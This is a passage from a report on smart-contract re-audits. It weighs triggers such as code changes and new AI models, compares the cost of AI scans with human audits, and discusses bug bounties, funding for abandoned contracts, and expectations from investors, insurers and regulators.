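Public evidence gives little support to any particular interval. QuillAudits' yearly review and zkSecurity's "every X months" are judgement calls. A fixed date does make a re-audit easier to budget for and schedule.

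### Events that could trigger a review

**A change in code or dependencies** is the least controversial trigger for a re-audit. Cyberscope, another audit firm, calls a meaningful code change the clearest reason for a follow-up audit, and OpenZeppelin also lists changed settings, new integrations and updates to outside software. QuillAudits gives the example of GMX, a trading protocol whose components had passed thorough audits but became vulnerable when combined in a new way.

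The evidence for this trigger is good but easy to overstate. In 46 of the 68 cases with an audit history, the attack went through something that no known audit had covered. Those cases include code deployed after the audit, but also stolen keys, compromised websites and contracts that nobody had asked the auditors to check. So 46 is a rough upper limit on the thefts that auditing every change could have stopped. OpenZeppelin goes further and says that audit misses didn't cause the industry's most significant exploits. Still, 20 smaller thefts exploited code that auditors had reviewed.

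**A rise in the funds held** makes sense in theory as a trigger for a re-audit, because a larger *V* shortens the best interval. Doubling the money shortens it by about 29%. The balance is public, so a team can automate the alert. Hacken counts ten projects with more than $50 million in deposits among the second quarter's victims, but doesn't report how many projects of that size escaped, so the count doesn't show whether large projects are at greater risk. The median loss in the ack3 data was $413,000, so a rule that covered only the richest contracts would miss most of the thefts.

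The release of a stronger AI model is the re-audit trigger that best fits the warning, because it can happen when the contract hasn't changed. Dedaub's tests support this trigger, since the typical agent's detection rate on old Solidity code roughly doubled in four months. So does the Zcash flaw, which a researcher found the day after a new model came out. But AI companies release models every few weeks, and many releases change little, so a team would do better to wait for a measured improvement on code like its own. For example, it could test each new model on a private set of its own past bugs and run a full scan only when the model finds noticeably more of them than earlier models did.

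zkSecurity suggests a related trigger, "new knowledge in the field." When researchers publish a new class of flaw, a team can search its old contracts for that class alone, which is much cheaper than a full review. After Zcash disclosed its missing constraint, any project with old cryptographic circuits had a reason to look for the same mistake that week.

### The price of a scan and the price of an audit

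The most useful public prices come from Mansouri, who gives about $756 per 10,000 lines of code for the heaviest pipeline in Dedaub's test, and $13 to $22 for a single prompt.

For a protocol of 12,000 lines, about the size of the largest in the test, the prices work out as follows:

| Review of 12,000 lines | One run | Monthly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | $16 to $26 | $190 to $320 |
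| Heaviest pipeline | $907 | $10,900 |

Mansouri doesn't give prices for the human audits, which took two to four people 4 to 30 working days. If everyone worked full time, that is 8 to 120 person-days, or $19,200 to $288,000 at eight hours a day and the $300 an hour assumed earlier. A year of monthly scans with the heaviest pipeline costs as much as four and a half days of one specialist's time.

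Re-auditing monthly is probably too often for code that doesn't change. Dedaub's single runs don't show how much a second run with the same model would add. Three runs a year, each after a real improvement in the models, would cost about $2,700.

Human audits could get cheaper too, but the need for manual review limits the savings. The audit firm Sigma Prime reports that AI has made its auditors faster, but has helped developers more. Manual review still takes about 60% of audit time because the firm needs it to find the roughly 20% of critical bugs that language models miss. Even if AI made the other 40% of the work free, an audit that costs $288,000 would still cost about $173,000.

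*AI is making crypto security cheaper, faster and harder to ignore* (2026), a news article that the exchange MEXC reposted, quotes a more dramatic forecast. Alexander Urbelis, chief information security officer at ENS Labs, says AI "pushes the price of a basic audit toward zero." His forecast covers only basic audits, and he thinks flaws involving economic incentives still need an experienced person.

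### Checking the findings

The scan prices don't include the work of deciding which findings are real. If a specialist checked the ten most severe findings, as Dedaub's staff did, and spent two hours on each, the checking would cost $6,000, compared with $907 for the scan. Over a year of monthly scans, checking would cost $72,000 and scanning $10,900.

A team can cut this bill by recording the findings it has already dismissed. If the first scan produces ten findings and each later one adds three new ones, a year of checking costs $25,800, which is still more than twice the price of the scans.

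A scan with three findings to check costs about $2,700, so under the interval formula the best interval for the $10 million contract falls from two years to about four months. With ten findings per scan, it is about six months. The formula overstates the benefit of a scan, though, because it assumes that every review removes all the flaws current tools can find, and a scan on its own misses more than a scan combined with expert review. Scans are a reasonable way to cover the gaps between audits if somebody on the team can judge the results. David Schwed, chief operating officer of the security firm SVRN, warns in the article MEXC reposted that a team without such a person gets only a false sense of security.

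Bug bounties offer another way to pay for repeated review, without an auditor's fixed fee. The Block reports that Immunefi's platform paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, or roughly $16,000 each. Immunefi examined 593 bounty programs from January 2021 to February 2026 and found that nearly every long-running one had turned up a critical bug. (Immunefi runs the programs, and some of those bugs were presumably in code that developers added later.)

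But projects that offer bounties still have to check the reports they receive, and in 2026 the number of reports rose sharply. HackenProof's 6,100 reports a month were part of a wider increase. Submissions to Immunefi rose 136% in the first nine months compared with a year earlier, according to Ng. Reports also increased outside crypto. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) describes report volume more than doubling across the industry after February's model releases. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in six months, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

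Platforms have responded mainly by using AI to sort the reports. Ng reports that HackenProof lets AI handle 70% of submissions without a person and aims for 85% by the end of 2026. At 6,100 reports a month, the remaining 30% is about 1,830, fewer than the roughly 2,500 that arrived in December 2025. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* puts its own AI triage at $2 a report, or less than $3,000 for the half-year's 1,390 reports. The system agrees with human decisions 85% of the time, so a person would have decided about 210 of those reports differently. The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the 210 were real flaws that the AI rejected, and rejecting even one could cost more than the system ever saves.

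Immunefi has introduced a tool that flags likely duplicates before a researcher submits a report. HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identities, which deters spammers but may also discourage the anonymous white hats who have rescued money from old contracts.

Some bounty programs charge researchers to submit reports. Since October, the team behind Firedancer, a program for running the Solana blockchain, has required researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. In *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported*, Immunefi also advertises "pay-to-submit pricing" to keep out spam.

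A charge for submitting a report deters bad reports when it exceeds what they can expect to earn. With an average reward of $16,000 and a charge of $100, submitting a report pays off if it has more than a 0.6% chance of being valid. A $100 charge would stop people from submitting thousands of unchecked reports, but it wouldn't deter someone whose reports are wrong 95% of the time. A much higher charge would discourage honest researchers, who can't know whether somebody else has already reported the same flaw. zkSecurity wants submitters of bad reports to bear more of the cost but isn't convinced that a charge per report is the right way to do it. It also warns against closing a bounty because of bad reports, since that removes a way to report flaws that every other defense missed.

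### Contracts whose makers have gone

An abandoned contract has nobody to receive bug reports or pay for scans. Its depositors have the most to lose, but few would pay for a scan themselves. If 1,000 people each have $400 in a contract, a depositor who buys a $907 scan pays the full price and gets a thousandth of the benefit, so withdrawing the $400 is cheaper and safer.

Hacken recommends that before developers leave a deprecated contract, they keep paying for monitoring, bounty and audit coverage until its balance reaches zero, and allow only withdrawals in the meantime. This is good advice, but if some depositors never return, the developers would have to pay indefinitely. A departing team would have to leave about $363,000, earning 3% a year, to fund monthly scans with the heaviest pipeline, not counting the cost of the checking. It would be cheaper for most teams to track down the depositors.

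Charitable and shared funds could also pay for re-audits. Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes a six-month program, launched with three security groups in late 2024, that paid stipends to individuals doing security work for the public good. Miller's *Ethereum Foundation Launches $1 Million Audit Subsidy Program for Builders* (2026) reports that the foundation also started a $1 million audit subsidy in April 2026. The subsidy is for teams building projects, so it doesn't help with abandoned contracts, which have no team to apply.

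TheDAO Security Fund looks more promising. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. An attacker robbed the fund in 2016, and some of the recovered ether was never claimed. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) says the new fund controls more than 75,000 ether and will stake most of it, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for a yield. It estimated the yield at $8 million a year in early 2026. Ether then lost around 40% of its value by June, so the same yield in ether would be worth about $4.8 million.

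The fund's first round offered 500 ether, or about $1 million, according to Giveth (2026). In Nexus Mutual and OpenCover's *The State of Crypto Insurance* (2026), the fund's director, Griff Green, says 134 projects took part. That averages about $7,500 per project, enough for 25 hours of a specialist's time at $300 an hour. Green also plans rounds in which teams compete to solve a defined security problem, with about 200 security experts helping to judge the proposed solutions. Searching ownerless contracts would suit that format.

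Searching 10,000 contracts once would cost $12,200 at the $1.22 per contract in Anthropic's 2025 test. Most of the grant would have to pay for people to check the findings, look for the owners and organize rescues. The fund would also need a policy on what its researchers may do when they find a flaw and nobody answers.

### What investors, insurers and regulators ask for

Outside pressure could lead teams to pay for re-audits they wouldn't otherwise think worth the money. Federico Bagiotti, head of risk management at the investment firm Abraxas Capital, says in Hacken's second-quarter report that inadequate security was the most frequent reason for turning down an otherwise attractive investment that quarter. The examples include "stale or limited-scope audits" and missing safeguards such as timelocks. Bagiotti doesn't say how old an audit has to be to count as stale.

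Hacken itself advises investors to stop accepting the label "audited" and to check what an audit covered, how recent it is, and whether it matches the deployed code. An investor can do most of this in an hour with the report and a blockchain explorer. Comparing the audited code with the deployed code would catch problems that checking the date alone would miss.

Abraxas may not be typical. Steven Wisbrun, manager of the hedge fund M1 Capital, told Nexus Mutual and OpenCover that DeFi's users are mostly retail and respond to advertised yields rather than risk management. He expects protocols to disclose their risks properly only when investors start demanding it. In the same publication, Alessandro Buser of the DeFi fund Dialectic says overall risk is at an all-time low because most of the money sits in a few protocols with long track records. An investor who thinks that way will trust five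 years without a theft more than a fresh audit.

Insurers have said more about how companies are run than about the age of audits. DA Insured, which focuses on regulated custodians and some exchanges, tells Hacken that it most values independent reports on a company's controls. One example is SOC 2 Type II, which tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. These reports cover things like access to keys, not the logic of a smart contract. Buser says DeFi risk is so hard to measure that insurers add large safety margins to their prices. If insurers had data on how risk changes with the age of an audit, they could offer a discount for a recent audit, which would give teams a direct reason to pay for one.

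European regulation comes closer to requiring repeated checks, but of companies rather than contracts. Crypto firms licensed under MiCA, the European Union's crypto law, must also follow DORA, its rules on the digital resilience of financial companies. Hacken matches the second quarter's main losses to DORA's provisions on protecting keys, limiting access, finding single points of failure and detecting unusual activity. None of the provisions it lists sets a maximum age for a smart contract audit. Hacken also says supervisors in practice have mostly looked at a written security policy and a single penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems. In the United States, the GENIUS Act regulates issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value), but Hacken finds no equivalent there to DORA's security rules.

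Courts could eventually set a standard of their own. Urbelis expects cheap AI reviews to change what counts as reasonable care. A team used to be able to say that another audit cost too much, but that is harder to argue when a scan costs $26. In the article MEXC reposted, Urbelis argues that a future plaintiff could reply that a suitable tool existed, that it was cheap, and that the team should have caught the flaw. A clean AI report would not be a defense. This is one security officer's prediction, not a court ruling, but a team with an old contract and identifiable owners has reason to take it seriously.
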